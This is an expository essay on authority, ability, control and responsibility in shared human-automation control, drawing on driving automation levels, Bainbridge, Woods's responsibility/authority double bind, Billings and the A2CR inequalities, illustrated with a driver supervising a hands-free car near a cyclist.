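# Authority, Ability, Control and Responsibility in Shared Human-Automation Control

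## Shared control, function allocation and the meanings of responsibility

In shared human-automation control, in the broad sense, a person and a machine carry out one task together. Airline pilots share control with autopilots, plant operators with process controllers, and drivers with cars that steer and brake for them. Most of the research comes from human factors, the field that studies how people work with technology, with contributions from philosophers and lawyers. Much of it concerns people who are held responsible for outcomes they had no means to change.

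A current example is MB.Drive Assist Pro, a Mercedes-Benz system. DeMattia, in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*, reports that it can take the car across a city from starting point to destination. The driver must still pay attention, keep her hands on the wheel and take over when needed. Suppose a driver has supervised such a car for twenty minutes when it pulls out to pass a parked van while a cyclist is coming the other way.

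Human factors researchers distinguish between a driver's ability, authority, control and responsibility. Suppose a car has been steering itself for twenty minutes when it nears a cyclist. The driver's ability is what she can do. If she saw the cyclist early, she can brake or steer back, but if she was looking at a shop window, or the gap closes faster than a person can react, she can do very little. Her authority is what she may do, which is to overrule the car at any moment or switch the system off. Her control is what she in fact influences. She chose the destination and turned the system on, but since then a motor has done the steering under her hands. Her responsibility is what she will answer for. Her duty as driver covers the whole trip, including the twenty minutes that the system drove.

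### Dividing the work

Engineers decided much of the driver's role before she bought the car. Function allocation is the design decision about whether a human or automation performs each part of the work. A common breakdown of the work comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) describes it as four steps: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each step separately and to any degree, from not at all to fully.

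In the example, sensors pick up the van, software classifies it as stationary and selects a path around it, and a motor turns the wheel. An alarm that sounds when a car drifts out of its lane covers only the first two of these four steps, and the driver does the rest. The Mercedes system covers all four, which gives the driver the new job of checking them. Parasuraman and colleagues argue more generally that automation changes human activity as well as replacing some of it.

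### Sharing, trading and supervising

In 1978, in work on undersea robots, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank named two ways a person and a computer can work on a task together. In shared control, both work on it at the same time. In traded control, they work on it at different times, and control passes from one to the other in a handover.

*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) gives examples of both kinds of control. Some lane-keeping systems share control by applying a gentle turning force to the steering wheel while the driver steers. Both forces affect the wheel's angle, so the driver can feel what the system is doing and push against it. Adaptive cruise control, which holds a set distance from the car in front, is traded control because it manages the speed until the driver takes back the pedals. A driver can use both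 systems at once, sharing control of the steering while trading control of the speed. Automatic emergency braking is also traded control, but in that case the machine takes over from the driver.

The strict definition of shared control is narrower than everyday use. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) requires that person and machine act together in one cycle of perceiving and acting, on a task that either could do alone in ideal conditions. A warning light does not qualify because it helps only with perceiving. The computer that keeps an unstable military aircraft in the air does not qualify either, because no pilot could stabilize the aircraft unaided.

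De Winter and colleagues complain that even human factors experts say "shared control" when they mean that a machine controls and a person watches. This loose usage matters when assigning blame, because it suggests that the driver helped control every movement of the car, but the driver of the Mercedes mostly supervises. She comes closer to sharing control when she nudges the car through awkward spots that other systems could not handle, as King (2026) describes in *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*.

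That role is called supervisory control. William Ferrell and Sheridan introduced the term in 1967 for people operating a distant robot, which could reach some goals by itself while the person set the intermediate ones. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, lists six things a supervisor does: plan, instruct the machine, monitor it, notice when it fails or finishes, intervene, and learn from experience. The driver picks a route and enters it. She then watches the road and the car, spots the van and the cyclist, takes the wheel if she must, and remembers next time that the system misjudges parked vans. She could do the other five well on every trip for a year, and nobody would know from that whether she could manage the intervention.

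### Levels of automation

Researchers also rank these arrangements on scales. Sheridan and Verplank proposed one with ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. The usual scale for cars comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and has six levels, numbered 0 to 5. According to its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), systems at Levels 0 to 2 only support a driver, while those at Levels 3 to 5 perform the complete driving task.

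The important distinction here is between Level 2 and Level 3. A Level 2 car steers and manages its speed, and a chart from SAE (2022) gives the person's duty as "You must constantly supervise". A Level 3 car drives itself under set conditions, and the duty becomes "When the feature requests, you must drive".

A large part of the difference between Level 2 and Level 3 is how quickly the person must take over. A Level 2 driver must be ready to do the whole job immediately and must notice for herself when to do it. The role table in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* calls the person at Level 3 a "fallback-ready user". The handover is not immediate, as CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains, so an inattentive person gets some time to prepare.

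Mercedes classes Drive Assist Pro as Level 2, so the driver is responsible for noticing the cyclist. King calls it "Level 2++", which implies a more capable car but leaves the driver's responsibility unchanged. Other carmakers are working on systems that would reduce that responsibility. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*, reports that General Motors will introduce its "eyes-off" system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ. Lambert (2026), in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*, reports that Volkswagen has begun Level 3 tests in Hefei, China, and aims for deliveries in 2027.

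The levels of driving automation list who is supposed to do what, rather than measuring what people and cars actually do. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, published jointly by SAE and the International Organization for Standardization, explicitly defines a "role" as the one the design foresees. A driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver, and is neglecting it. A level therefore specifies the driver's duty, but not whether an ordinary person can perform it for an hour at a stretch.

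### The work that remains for the operator

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about process plants, with some examples from flight decks, gives reasons to doubt it. Designers who think of the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they can't work out how to automate. These are the hard parts of the job, and automating the easy parts makes them harder, because doing the easy parts kept the operator in practice and informed.

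Bainbridge observed that an experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects. Physical skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has only been watching may perform like a beginner. Operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the work demands more skill than average. They also need time to understand the current situation. Operators of manually run plants sometimes came to the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, whereas the driver who looks up at the cyclist has only a second or two.

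Attention is also limited. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. A road offers more to look at than those displays did, though a quiet motorway may not offer much more. Many highway trips last longer than half an hour, and DeMattia reports that Mercedes will bring a hands-free system to some US highways from spring 2027, at speeds of up to 85 miles per hour.

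The last difficulty would remain even if the operator paid perfect attention. A company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the computer is doing it well. Bainbridge called this monitoring task impossible and described the resulting job as "very boring but very responsible".

Human factors researchers say that such a person is "out of the loop". The loop is the control cycle of perceiving the situation, choosing an action, acting, and perceiving the result. Someone steering by hand repeats it continuously. When the system steers, she no longer acts, and after a while she may also stop looking and thinking ahead. Getting back into the loop takes time, and she may have to do it in an emergency.

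*Ironies of Automation* is a review and an argument, with no experiment of its own, and some of its claims have better evidence than others. De Winter and colleagues found little experimental proof that automation erodes skill. A proper test would have to keep one group of operators away from the automation for a long period while another group kept using it. They cite a 1958 laboratory study in which people practised holding a model plane level and on target, then returned one to two years later and did worse for the first fifteen minutes. They also cite studies in which automated driving improved people's awareness of the road, which can happen when drivers have a reason to stay attentive. People who supervise automation often fall out of the loop, but some drivers avoid this in some conditions.

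### Senses of responsibility

If the car hits the cyclist, people will say the driver was responsible, and they could mean several things. Douer and Meyer take four senses of "responsibility" from the philosophical literature.

| Sense | Meaning | In the driver's case |
|---|---|---|
| Role responsibility | The duties attached to a position | As driver, she has to watch the road and take over when necessary |
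| Causal responsibility | An actual contribution to the outcome | The system steered toward the cyclist, and she braked late |
| Moral responsibility | Deserving blame or praise | She deserves blame if she was reading messages, and little or none if nobody could have reacted in time |
| Legal liability | A legal obligation to pay or be punished, with or without fault | A court orders her, or Mercedes, to compensate the cyclist |

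Role responsibility is prospective. The driver has a duty to make sure the car hits nobody from the moment she sets off, even if the trip passes without incident. Blame and liability are retrospective and arise only after something has gone wrong. Causal responsibility is also retrospective, but it does not by itself imply blame. For example, low sun in a camera lens can be causally responsible for a collision.

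The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated some of these senses with a story about a drunken sea captain, which the chapter *Hart on Responsibility* discusses. Hart's own list consists of role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility. People have capacity responsibility if they can understand and control what they do, so a driver who faints at the wheel loses it. Capacity responsibility overlaps with what human factors researchers call ability, which also includes outside resources such as time and information.

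A person can be responsible for an event in one of these senses but hardly at all in another. Douer and Meyer observe that an operator's assigned role does not determine how much the operator's actions contribute to what happens. The Mercedes driver had the full role of driver, but her causal contribution to the swerve may have been almost nothing, apart from switching the system on and failing to stop it. Philosophers disagree about whether blame should depend on her role or her contribution.

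### The rule

Human factors researchers have proposed a rule for such cases: an operator's responsibility should not exceed the operator's authority, ability and actual control.

One can read this as a claim about fairness, that it is wrong to blame the driver for a collision she could not prevent. One can also read it as a claim about safety, that a duty nobody can perform does not protect anyone, which gives the cyclist more reason to complain than the driver. Or it can be a working rule for designers, who would check before the car goes on sale that the driver has the permission, skill, information and time for each of her duties. Where something is missing, they would change either the car or the duty.

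The right remedy can depend on the reading. Suppose Mercedes promised to pay for every crash while the system was on, and to defend the driver in court. That would remove much of the unfairness to her, but the cyclist would be no safer unless the cost led the company to change the car.

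## Being responsible without having authority

The part of the rule about authority owes much to work from the 1980s on expert systems, programs that stored specialists' knowledge as rules and used it to give advice on problems such as diagnosing a patient or a broken machine. The programs could not act on their own advice, so a physician or technician decided whether to follow it. David Woods argued in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985) that this arrangement could separate authority from responsibility in practice, even though it seems to keep both with the same person.

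### Accept or reject

Woods, then a researcher at Westinghouse, described a hypothetical "computer consultant". The user starts a session, and the program asks for data, which the user collects and types in. The program then produces a solution. The user may be able to ask for an explanation, usually a justification of that solution. The user then acts on the solution or overrides it.

The designers of such a program concentrate on making its answers usually correct. Like the designers Bainbridge criticized, they leave the user the tasks they have not automated, in this case gathering data and catching wrong answers. Woods observed that the user becomes an interface between the machine and the outside world. The program sets the questions and their order, so a user can finish a session without having worked on the problem at all.

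If the program's answer is wrong and a patient suffers, the user is responsible, which seems fair if the user could have overridden the program. Woods doubted that users really had this power, because they receive a finished answer and in practice can only accept or reject it. A user who rejects a correct answer may face serious consequences for the mistake.

Woods warned that users of the program might go to one of two extremes. They might reject all its output, finding or inventing reasons to call the program unreliable. Or they might never override it, and so give up a decision they were still responsible for. Woods called this a responsibility/authority double bind.

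Unequal blame for different mistakes can produce the second extreme. Suppose a physician thinks the program is wrong with probability *p*, and that whenever it is wrong her own diagnosis is right. She expects blame *B*₁ if she overrides a correct answer and *B*₂ if she accepts a wrong one. Overriding reduces her expected blame only if *p* is greater than *B*₁ / (*B*₁ + *B*₂). If a mistaken override brings nine times as much blame as a mistaken acceptance, she has to be more than 90% sure that the program is wrong. At 60%, she protects herself by accepting its answer, even though her patient would probably do better with hers. If a mistaken acceptance brings much more blame than a mistaken override, she will reject answers that are probably right.

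Woods noted that someone who refers a problem to a human specialist generally passes on both authority and responsibility, so the specialist becomes the main problem solver rather than an adviser. A cardiologist who takes over a case, for example, makes the decisions and is responsible for them. An expert system can take over the diagnosis, but it cannot be held responsible, so the responsibility stays with the physician who consulted it.

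Woods left readers to judge how closely real programs resembled the hypothetical one. He did cite earlier reports of the same problem among users of simpler decision aids and in a 1976 evaluation of a steel mill, where the design of the automation neglected the operators' new role as supervisors.

### Procedures and expert systems at work

*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) gave a more general definition, which covers written rules as well as programs. People are in a responsibility-authority double bind when they are responsible for an outcome but lack the authority to take the actions they see as necessary. Whatever they decide, others can later accuse them of error. The book summarizes two investigations of such binds.

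Hirschhorn published a case study of a nuclear power plant in 1993. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission encouraged utilities to write detailed work procedures. The managers of this plant went further and demanded verbatim compliance with all of them. But the procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradicted each other, and situations came up that their writers had not foreseen. If a procedure was inadequate, a worker was in the wrong for departing from it, but also for following it, because the job came out badly.

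The operators, mechanics and technicians were licensed professionals who could face personal fines for errors. They could request changes to procedures, but the process was slow and cumbersome, and waiting for permission every time would have delayed the plant's work. Hirschhorn reported that they and their supervisors felt accountable for events they could neither influence nor control. They coped by developing a "covert work system", which one of them described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said".

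Other research on nuclear operators, which Woods and colleagues also cite, suggests why neither strict obedience nor free improvisation would have solved the problem. Operators who used paper instructions during simulated and real accidents made two kinds of error. Some kept following the instructions after circumstances had changed. Others correctly saw that the instructions no longer fitted but adapted them badly, for instance by missing a side effect. If an employer punishes both kinds of error, operators risk punishment whether they follow the instructions or adapt them.

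In the other investigation, Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) studied technicians who used an expert system to diagnose faults. Much like the hypothetical consultant of 1985, the system controlled the problem-solving through questions and answers, and the technician supplied the data. Technicians who wanted to think about the fault themselves had to do so in parallel with the dialogue. The arrangement proved brittle when complications arose. Somebody had to deal with unusual conditions, mistakes in carrying out the system's instructions and bugs in the system, but a person who only supplied data was badly placed to do so.

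Calling the machine's answer "advice" did not remove the bind, according to Woods and colleagues. Once the outcome is known, a critic can find fault with the technician in three of the four possible cases, and sometimes in the same case that might have earned her praise:

| | The system was right | The system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **She followed it** | No complaint | She should have noticed the mistake |
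| **She overrode it** | She ignored good advice | Praise if her own diagnosis worked, blame if it failed |

### Billings's premise

In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, the NASA physician Charles Billings (1991) turned the same concern into a design principle for aviation. He noted that, by law, pilots bear the ultimate responsibility for the safety of a flight, and that US federal regulations give the pilot in command almost unlimited authority to fulfil it. He concluded that pilots and air traffic controllers must keep their authority if they are to remain responsible.

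Engineers cannot work out what to build from a legal rule alone. Billings added the premise that automation can fail, and that digital equipment fails unpredictably. The human operator's job includes noticing the failure, correcting its effects and carrying on safely until the automation works again. Billings argued that because nobody can make automation failure-proof, designers should not give it the ability to prevent the operator from doing that job.

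Some electronic engine controllers of the time cut an engine to idle when they detected that it was turning too fast, regardless of whether the aircraft's other engines were running, and the pilot could not disable this feature. The pilot still had full legal authority over the aircraft but, in practice, no authority over that engine. In a 1997 workshop talk, which a blog reposted as *issues concerning human centered* (2017), Billings said that removing an operator's authority might take only a line or two of code.

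That talk also defined full authority as having the means to intervene constructively. This goes beyond permission to include part of what human factors researchers now call ability. Billings therefore held that people in command must be actively involved in the work, be well informed about it and be able to monitor machines that behave predictably. A pilot who is allowed to overrule the autopilot but cannot tell what it is doing would not meet these requirements.

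In *Human-centred automation for ATM*, Dekker, once Billings's research assistant, recalls Billings applying this reasoning to "Free Flight", a plan for air traffic to fly less regular routes. Its supporters accepted that controllers would be unable to detect every conflict between aircraft and would have to rely on automation. Billings objected that people would still hold the controller ultimately responsible, and that it is wrong to hold someone responsible for something without giving them full authority over it. For Dekker, this made the design an ethical problem as well as a practical one.

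Billings's principle, though, is that people must have authority if they are to stay responsible, so an airline or a regulator could also satisfy it by relieving them of the responsibility, as happens when a physician refers a patient to a specialist. Billings ruled this out because the law made pilots and controllers responsible and because someone had to be there when the automation failed. The second reason supports keeping a capable person in charge, but it does not show that this person should take all the blame. The 1997 talk's position that human operators are "entirely responsible" for what people and machines do together is therefore a strong claim. Whether a pilot's decision should always prevail over the automation's is a separate dispute.

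### How strong is the evidence?

The argument's main empirical premise is that splitting authority from responsibility makes people work worse. An experiment could test this, but not whether it is fair to blame people for what they had no authority to change. Woods and colleagues described the results as "limited but consistent". In their reading, the split seems to make an organization worse at handling surprises that go beyond its planned routines.

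The evidence is limited. They rely mainly on the two investigations, one of which Woods co-wrote, and their summary gives no participant numbers or error rates for either and describes no comparison group with the same duties but more authority. Without such a group, it is hard to separate the effects of lacking authority from those of bad procedures or a poor program. For example, the technicians' trouble may have come from being left out of the reasoning, which could also cause trouble for a technician with full authority.

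The nuclear study also fits Woods's 1985 prediction imperfectly. The split between responsibility and authority did harm, but less dramatically than he had feared. The workers quietly took the authority they needed, rather than rejecting the procedures wholesale or following them blindly. This kept the plant running, but it left each of them exposed if an adaptation went wrong. It also meant that the official procedures no longer described how people did the work.

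The study is not a case against written procedures. Adler (1996), in *Two types of bureaucracy*, distinguished formal rules that help employees master their tasks from rules that managers use to force effort and compliance, and argued that employees' attitudes depend on which kind they face. Mechanics may welcome a checklist they can question and correct, but the same checklist can trap them if policy requires them to follow it word for word.

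There is better evidence that observers blame people for bad outcomes regardless of how well they acted. In *Perspectives on Human Error*, Woods and Cook describe experiments in which two groups judge the same decision, but one group learns that it ended badly and the other that it ended neutrally. The group that learns of the bad outcome judges the decision more severely. Caplan, Posner and Cheney found in 1991 that anaesthesiologists rating other practitioners' care consistently called it substandard when the patient had come to harm, and acceptable when identical care had done no harm.

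In hindsight experiments, beginning with Fischhoff's in 1975, people who knew how an event turned out overestimated how predictable it had been. The effect persisted even when researchers warned them about it and asked them to guard against it. A reviewer who knows that the expert system was wrong will therefore tend to think that the technician should have noticed the error.

These experiments support the claim that people in a double bind can expect blame either way. However, they varied the outcome and not the authority of the person under review. A reviewer with hindsight can also blame a surgeon who had complete freedom of action. The double bind differs in that the person blamed could not do what he or she thought necessary.

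### More information or more options

A designer might hope to solve the problem by giving the user better explanations, without changing who decides. Woods suggested thinking about this with signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal from noise. In this theory, a person who filters a machine's answers has a sensitivity, which is how well she can tell right answers from wrong ones, and a criterion, which is how much evidence she needs before she rejects an answer, given how bad each kind of mistake would be.

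Good information improves sensitivity. In a 1984 experiment by Smith and Goodman, people assembling an electrical circuit made fewer errors when their instructions explained the circuit's structure and function instead of only listing the steps. Similarly, a good explanation of the program's answer might raise a physician's confidence that it is wrong from 60% to 95%, which would be enough for her to override it in the earlier example.

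But the explanation doesn't change the consequences she faces, and she would still give in whenever she was only 80% sure. Information would have helped even less at the nuclear plant, where a mechanic could know for certain that a procedure was wrong and still break a rule by departing from it. More information can therefore help someone who has the formal power to override, but does little for someone who lacks it.

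Extra options help only if they affect the result. Woods quoted two designers who proposed letting physicians enter the facts they considered important, even if the program did not use them, to make physicians more willing to accept its answers. The proposal gave physicians no more influence over those answers. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) say that users should be able both to see what the automation is doing and will do next, and to redirect it easily when they see a need.

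Woods's remedy in 1985 was to have the physician make a plan first and the program then criticize it by pointing out a side effect or a missing precondition. Studies of advisers helping university computer users gave this idea some support. In the unsatisfactory meetings, the adviser asked for facts, thought for a while and announced a solution, often to a narrower problem than the one the user had. In the more successful meetings, the adviser and user worked out together what the problem was.

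A program that criticizes a physician's plans gives her back most of the decision. She is still not entirely free to disagree with the program, because she will look careless if she dismisses a warning that later proves correct.

Authority also comes too late if the user receives it only after the machine has finished. Woods quoted a complaint from 1984 about software for designing computer chips. The program was meant to do the whole job without the engineer's involvement, but it stopped with five wires unconnected and left him to fix them. He could connect them however he liked, but he did not know why the program had placed anything where it did, and he had to rethink the entire problem.

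## The four concepts and the limits between them

The engineer with the five unconnected wires had enough authority but too little knowledge. A designer would fix missing permission and missing knowledge in different ways, so a rule that covers both must define them separately.

In 2012, while working on highly automated cars, Frank Flemisch and five other researchers defined ability, authority, control and responsibility for any "actor", human or machine. They also set limits on how much of one an actor should have relative to the others. *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) builds on these definitions.

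### Definitions

An actor has control if it influences a situation so that the situation develops or stays the way the actor prefers. Control usually requires the full control loop. Some influence is too weak to count as control, and Flemisch and colleagues later described control as influence with "an impact beyond a threshold". For example, a passenger who gasps may influence the driver without controlling the car.

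In the paper, ability means having the skill or resources to perceive, to choose an adequate action or to carry it out. Resources include time, tools and staff, so a skilled driver who has half a second to avoid a collision lacks the ability to do so if it takes a full second.

Authority is what an actor may and may not do. The system's designer usually grants it in advance, and it affects how others later judge the actor, for example if the actor abused it. The group distinguished control authority, which is permission to exercise a certain share of control, from change authority, which is permission to change the shares. In one example, the car may steer but only the driver may change the shares, so the car can propose a change but cannot impose it.

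Responsibility covers both prospective and retrospective kinds, and the group saw the prospective kind as a way to motivate the actor. They also distinguished the responsibility an actor feels from the responsibility others assign and judge the actor by. For example, a driver who trusts her car may feel like a passenger while the law treats her as the driver. Conversely, *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites research suggesting that human operators take on a disproportionate share of the blame for failures but spread the credit for successes across the team.

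Ability makes control possible and authority makes it permissible, but an actor with both may still do nothing. A duty, or a sense of duty, can motivate the actor to take control. The actor's responsibility afterwards depends on that duty and on what the actor did.

### Parents, riders and captains

The group illustrated the concepts with partnerships without automation. In one, a parent and a young child come to a busy road hand in hand. The child is worse at judging traffic and so has less say in when to cross. The parent decides, can carry the child out of danger, and is fully responsible if something goes wrong.

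This case is easy because the parent has most of the authority, ability, control and responsibility. It becomes harder if the child pulls free and runs. For a few seconds the parent has authority but no control, and anyone who blames her must point to something earlier, such as how firmly she held the child's hand.

A horse is stronger and faster than its rider, but the rider normally has more authority. The rider can direct the horse closely with a tight rein or leave more to it with a loose one, but keeps most of the responsibility either way. The breeder or owner is responsible only if the horse behaves in a way people consider unacceptable for a horse.

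The group assigned the rider more authority than the horse, except in emergencies when the horse reacts before the rider notices the danger. Under the group's definitions, the horse's reaction looks more like control than authority, since nobody gave the horse permission. The loose rein also passes control to the horse but leaves responsibility with the rider, which fits poorly with the idea that more control should bring more responsibility.

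The distinction between control authority and change authority is useful in an airliner. The co-pilot has control while flying, but the captain may take over at any time. The captain usually has more experience, though not necessarily more ability in the situation at hand. The co-pilot is responsible for flying as well as his or her ability allows. If an inexperienced co-pilot causes an accident, the captain will usually share the responsibility, even without having touched the controls, because the captain could have stepped in.

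### The inequalities

Let *R* be the portion of a control task for which an actor is responsible in advance, *A* the portion for which the actor has authority, and *B* the portion that the actor is able to perform. The group's limits are then:

*R* ≤ *A* ≤ *B*

It follows that responsibility should not exceed ability either. "Portion" has to mean particular parts of the task, not just an amount. A driver who is responsible for 30% of a task and has authority over 40% of it is still outside the limit if she is responsible for the braking and has authority only over the steering. She must have authority over every part she is responsible for, and the ability to perform every part she has authority over.

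Two further conditions concern actual control. Whoever performs a part of the task should have the ability and authority for it, and whoever had more control should carry more responsibility. If a machine had that control, the people behind it carry the responsibility. The group called the whole set of conditions A2CR consistency, after authority, ability, control and responsibility. *Beyond Levels of Automation* (Flemisch, Herzberger and colleagues, 2024) restates it with "capability" instead of "ability".

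The group held that it would be unfair to give someone responsibility without enough authority and ability. It wanted to keep authority within ability because it is unwise to let people do what they cannot do properly. An operator could perhaps waive the limit that protects her by knowingly accepting a risky job for good pay, but she could not waive the limit on her authority in the same way, because it also protects the cyclist.

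The group gave a more general reason for the condition that responsibility should follow control. It warned that inconsistency between the two could build up tensions with bad results. In the extreme case, the automation does the whole task while the human keeps all the responsibility. This warning is mainly a prediction about consequences, although the extreme case also sounds unfair. The group did not test the prediction. Its driving experiments examined whether people understood and accepted different ways of passing control between driver and car.

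### A worked example

In a hypothetical version of the earlier example, the driver's car pulls out around a van towards a cyclist. This time, the car's software prevents her from cancelling an emergency stop, and the law holds her responsible for everything the car does.

| Part of the task | Able | Allowed | Acting | Answerable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to switch the system on | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver | Consistent |
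| Staying in lane on an empty road | Driver and car | Driver and car | Car | Driver | *R* ≤ *A* ≤ *B* holds, but responsibility does not follow control |
| Avoiding the cyclist with half a second left | Car, by braking | Driver and car | Car | Driver | *A* ≤ *B* and *R* ≤ *B* fail for the driver |
| Cancelling an emergency stop caused by a shadow | Driver | Car only | Car | Driver | *R* ≤ *A* fails for the driver |

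On the empty road, the driver has the skill, time and permission to steer, so she has the ability and authority her duty requires. But the car does the steering. Every Level 2 system would violate a rule that responsibility must follow control at every moment. However, the group wrote of the actor who "had" more control, and the past tense fits blame after a crash better than duties assigned in advance.

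With half a second left, the driver is still allowed to overrule the car but has no time to do so. Carmakers can deal with this by letting the car brake on its own. The 2012 group discussed an emergency of this kind, in which the automation took over because the driver would have reacted too slowly. The driver kept the authority to take control back, and so had more authority than ability. The group deliberately accepted this inconsistency with its own rule because the law of the time required that drivers always be able to override the car.

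When the car stops for a shadow, the driver can see the mistake and has time to correct it, but the software prevents her from doing so. Authority and ability also overlap in this case, because a software lock removes both the permission and the means to act. It still helps to know which one the designer took away, because an engineer can remove a lock but cannot make the driver react faster.

A check of the whole trip would probably miss both problems, because the driver could have handled nearly every minute of it and her ability looks ample on average. Designers also have to compare ability with duty at the worst moments.

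They also have to be careful what they count as the driver's ability. The 2012 definition includes the abilities of the resources at her disposal, so a carmaker could argue that she was able to avoid the cyclist because her car could brake in time. That argument would make the rule useless where it matters most. If the operator's job is to cope with an automation failure, the check should leave out any help from the part that failed.

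### Other uses of "authority"

Researchers who use "authority" in another sense would fill in the "Allowed" column differently. Woods was concerned with the power to override in practice, while the 2012 group treated authority as permission. *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation* (Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya, 2015) defines it as "the requirement for an agent to execute a task", which is closer to a job assignment.

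These uses can lead to different conclusions about the same cockpit. Suppose the co-pilot is flying and the captain is responsible for the flight. This is a mismatch under Ijtsma and colleagues' definition, because one person performs the task and another answers for the outcome. It need not be inconsistent under the 2012 definitions, since the captain is allowed to take over. Woods would ask whether the captain really could take over, for instance a few metres above the runway.

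Ijtsma and colleagues credit Woods with first identifying such mismatches, but their definition is much broader than his double bind and applies to nearly all delegation. They say mismatches create extra work because the responsible agent has to get information about the task, monitor whoever is doing it and perhaps intervene. This is unfair only if the responsible agent lacks the power, time or skill to do it. A design with many mismatches therefore requires a lot of monitoring, but doesn't necessarily put anyone in a double bind.

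### When power creates a duty

The 2012 group also reported two pressures in the opposite direction. People who think highly of their own ability tend to want authority to match. Someone who has the ability and authority to help a person in danger, but does not, may be held responsible afterwards. The group connected this with the line from *Spider-Man* that great power brings great responsibility.

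Neither pressure contradicts the inequalities, which set upper limits on responsibility and authority. The pressures push responsibility and authority up towards those limits. An actor whose responsibility, authority and ability all cover the same parts of a task would satisfy the inequalities and relieve both pressures.

People's wish for authority gives a designer little reason to grant it. The wish also depends on how able people think they are. If a driver overrates her skill and a designer gives her more authority as a result, the designer will break the rule's limit on authority.

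The duty to help has more moral force, and it limits what designers can achieve by reassigning duties. Suppose a Level 3 car is driving itself and has not asked the driver to take over. She looks up and sees a child run into the road, and the car seems to have missed the child. If she has time to brake, it is hard to believe that she may do nothing because the manual gives the job to the car. Her duty fits the rule, since she is both able and allowed to brake.

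A harder case is someone who is able to act but not allowed to. A mechanic at the nuclear plant that demanded verbatim compliance might realize that the next step in a procedure will injure a colleague. He has no authority to skip the step, so under the rule he has no responsibility to skip it. Many people would say he must skip it anyway, and would blame him if he didn't.

If they are right, responsibility can exceed official authority. The case does not show that it can exceed ability, because nobody is asking the mechanic to do the impossible. As a moral claim, the limit set by ability is therefore more secure than the one set by authority. The limit set by authority still makes good sense as a demand on the plant's managers, who should not put the mechanic in a position where he has to break a rule to do the right thing.

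### Measuring the portions

The four quantities in the inequalities have no common unit, so they can't be compared numerically. A researcher might measure ability by reaction times or success rates, authority by a list of permissions, control by a share of the steering, and responsibility by a share of the damages.

Engineers do put a number on authority in some narrow tasks. *Composite Nonlinear Trajectory Tracking Control of Co-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes a car that blends the driver's steering input *d* with an automatic controller's input *c*:

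steering angle = (1 − *σ*)*d* + *σc*

Here *σ*, which lies between 0 and 1, is the controller's authority, and 1 − *σ* is the driver's. If *σ* is 0.7, and the driver steers 10 degrees left while the controller steers 2 degrees right, the wheels turn 1.6 degrees left. To adjust *σ*, the car multiplies the two steering inputs and adds up the products over a recent period. The driver gets the larger weight if the total is negative, which means the two are steering in opposite directions, and the controller takes on more of the steering if the total is positive, which means they agree.

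This exactly measures something the 2012 group would probably call control, since it is a share of the actual influence on the steering. It doesn't show whether the driver had seen the cyclist or who should pay for a collision.

Responsibility is especially hard to quantify in advance. The parties to a lawsuit may split it into 20% and 80% after an accident, but the 2012 group observed that people usually describe it in words beforehand. The developers are responsible for a machine that behaves correctly by the standards of the time, and the operator is responsible for using it as the manual describes. The group still recommended thinking about the division during design, even if it is vague.

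Breaking the task into parts, as in the table, avoids much of the difficulty because most cells need only a yes or no. Ability, however, is still a matter of degree. If drivers given two seconds' warning avoid the cyclist in 70% of trials, someone has to decide whether that counts as being able to avoid the cyclist. That decision depends on how much risk is acceptable, which measurements of drivers can't determine. The inequalities are therefore more useful as a checklist than as a calculation.

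### Who answers for the machine

A machine can have ability, authority and control, but it makes no sense to punish one. The 2012 group assigned the machine's share of responsibility to the people and organizations behind it, such as its developers. The rule depends on this step because, if none of them takes that share, it may fall on the operator, whose responsibility then grows while her authority and ability stay the same.

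There is some evidence that observers shift responsibility this way. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 participants in total. The studies used stories about a two-member team that made a harmful mistake in processing bank loans. The human's teammate was either an AI or another person, and the stories left unclear who was at fault.

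In the first study, participants imagined being the human member. They rated their own responsibility at about 48 out of 100 when the teammate was an AI and about 41 when it was a person. The gap was between 9 and 14 points in the other studies, some of which asked about someone else's responsibility. Participants saw the AI as less autonomous than a human teammate, and this perception statistically accounted for the difference in ratings.

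These were imagined cases, and Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the studies. They also studied only how people divide responsibility within a team, so we don't know how much the participants would have assigned to a company that built the AI. Still, the participants' reasoning resembles the rule. They held the AI less responsible because they thought it had less freedom to act. But they moved its share to the teammate, who had no more control than a person working with a human colleague.

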